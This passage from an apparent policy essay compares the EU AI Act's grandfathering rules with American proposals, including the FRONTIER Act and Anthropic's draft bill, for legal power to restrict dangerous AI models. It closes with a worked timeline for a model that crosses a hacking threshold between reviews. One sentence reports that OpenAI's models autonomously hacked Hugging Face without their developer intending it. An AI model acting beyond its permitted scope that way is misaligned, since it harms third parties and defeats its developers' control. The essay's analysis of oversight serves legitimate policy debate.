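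Lifting a restriction can be as easy as imposing one without requiring the same evidence, since a failed test proves less than a successful one. Officials could lift a restriction after outsiders who were offered a reward for succeeding repeat the same test and fail. The developer would have a clear way to get the restriction lifted, but a weak test would not be enough.

### Notice, transition periods and older systems

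Firms need time to adapt when a class changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after officials publish it and applies only to duties that arise later. A developer that grows into the bill's middle size class has at least 90 days to publish a safety framework. Emergency orders take effect as soon as the developer receives them, but they must include a timeline for compliance.

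Article 111(2) of the AI Act gives much longer protection. Systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties started must meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The bans have no such exemption.

The exemption leaves a large gap. Suppose two companies sell equivalent recruitment software, one from 1 December 2027 and the other from the next day, when the high-risk duties start. The earlier seller can avoid those duties indefinitely if it doesn't change the design, while its competitor must meet them all, even though both products pose the same risk to job applicants. The sixteen-month postponement widened the gap, because systems that reach the market during those months now also qualify for the exemption.

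It is also unclear what counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements). Many older systems will never have had this assessment. The rule could also discourage improvements, since a company that redesigns its software to remove a bias might make it subject to every high-risk duty. A system can also become more harmful without any change in design, for instance because far more employers use it.

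The Act treats older general-purpose models differently, giving developers that released them before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This protects past investment for a while, and then everybody follows the same rules. A deadline like this would have been a better choice for recruitment software too.

Article 111(2) seems to do little to protect firms affected by later reclassifications, because its cut-off depends on when the duties first applied. If the Commission added a use to the list in 2030, a system sold since 2028 would apparently have to comply as soon as the delegated act applied. The Commission would need to set a transition period each time, and firms cannot know in advance how long it would be.

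### Who could stop a model under the American proposals

Before introducing the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) lists its main provisions on catastrophic risk. They include $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents, and licensed auditors, but not a power to stop a dangerous model.

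Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework so far but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. Under the draft, developers might not have to do anything meaningful about an auditor's findings. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Bullock thought courts would read this provision broadly. The FRONTIER Act turned one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would override a more specific set of state rules, on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date.

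In June 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. The framework would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill based on these ideas, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

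| Measure | Who decides | What officials must show | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing inside the department, 45-day limit |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Federal court review, 90-day limit |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | The court's own judgement, before any restriction |

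Critics thought Anthropic's test would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also criticised the draft for letting only Congress, and not the department, update the standards. But he thought it dealt with company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

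Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse. He said the company wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can on urgent workplace dangers, and accepted that the standard should not be so strict that nobody uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a restraining order without notice. American workplace safety law limits such an order to five days.

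Mowshowitz is right about the first few days, when waiting for a court could be dangerous. Cimino's concern is stronger for longer measures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues the provisional order, appoints the hearing officer and decides whether to make the order final. The Secretary consults the department's AI security chief but does not need that official's agreement. A developer that has quarrelled with the administration would have little reason to trust this process. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary impose a short order and require a court to confirm anything longer.

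Neither proposal would clearly have prevented the June letters to Anthropic. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER Act. But Lutnick justified the letters by citing the danger of foreign military use, and officials could give that reason again. Anthropic's draft would bar other officials from suspending a model, though Cimino said it did not replace export controls.

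Another House bill would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency power to shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Capability is a much looser test than imminent risk, because a model may be capable of harm even when its safeguards work well. Legislators introduced the bill after OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. The hack also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act in August, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

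### A cyber threshold crossed between reviews

Hacking is the easiest danger to cover with a combined design because, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues, a model either exploits a flaw or fails to. Suppose a law combines the FRONTIER Act's time limits with a published test and a court's decision on any lasting restriction. A model crosses the threshold if, in at least five of ten attempts, it breaks into a defended network it has never seen. The yearly review finds that a model is below the threshold. Two months later, its developer gives it better tools, and an evaluator records six successes.

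| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −60 | Yearly review leaves the model in its ordinary class |
| 0 | Evaluator records six successes in ten attempts |
| 3 | Last day for the evaluator to alert the department |
| 5 | Secretary issues a provisional order |
| 15 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 45 | Last day for the court to confirm or reject the order |
| 50 | Provisional order lapses if nobody has confirmed it |
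| 305 | Next yearly review |

Between days 3 and 5, officials check whether weaker public models can do the same. If they can, the alarm is false and has used little more than staff time. If they cannot, the Secretary limits the model's hacking functions to verified security professionals, while other users keep access to the rest of the model. Because this restriction is narrow, a false alarm causes smaller losses, which makes a sensitive trigger easier to justify under the break-even formula. The restriction would achieve little if the developer had already published the model's weights.

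Ten attempts are too few to be conclusive, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass by luck about 15% of the time. The evaluator therefore runs ten fresh attempts before the court decides, and the court confirms the order only if the model passes again. A 30% model would pass both rounds only about 2% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 70% would pass one round 95% of the time and both rounds 91% of the time. Officials can act at once on the first round, and the second removes most false alarms within weeks, though it also releases a few dangerous models.

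If the model fails the second round, the court rejects the order and the model returns to its ordinary class. The next yearly review examines why the alarm was false and whether the test needs to change. If the developer has meanwhile built safeguards that outside testers cannot get past, it can apply to end the restriction early and must receive an answer within 14 days.

If the model passes and the court confirms the order on day 45, the restriction runs until day 135. The department must present fresh evidence to renew it then, and again on day 225 to extend it to day 315. The yearly review falls on day 305, ten days before the order would expire. Officials can use that review to replace the order with a permanent class defined by the ability to break into defended networks, which would also cover later models with that ability. Other developers would then have 180 days to comply. With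 the schedule alone, nobody would have had to look at the model until the yearly review, and with the nine-month lag from the earlier illustration, a new class would have taken effect about 19 months after the evaluator's test.
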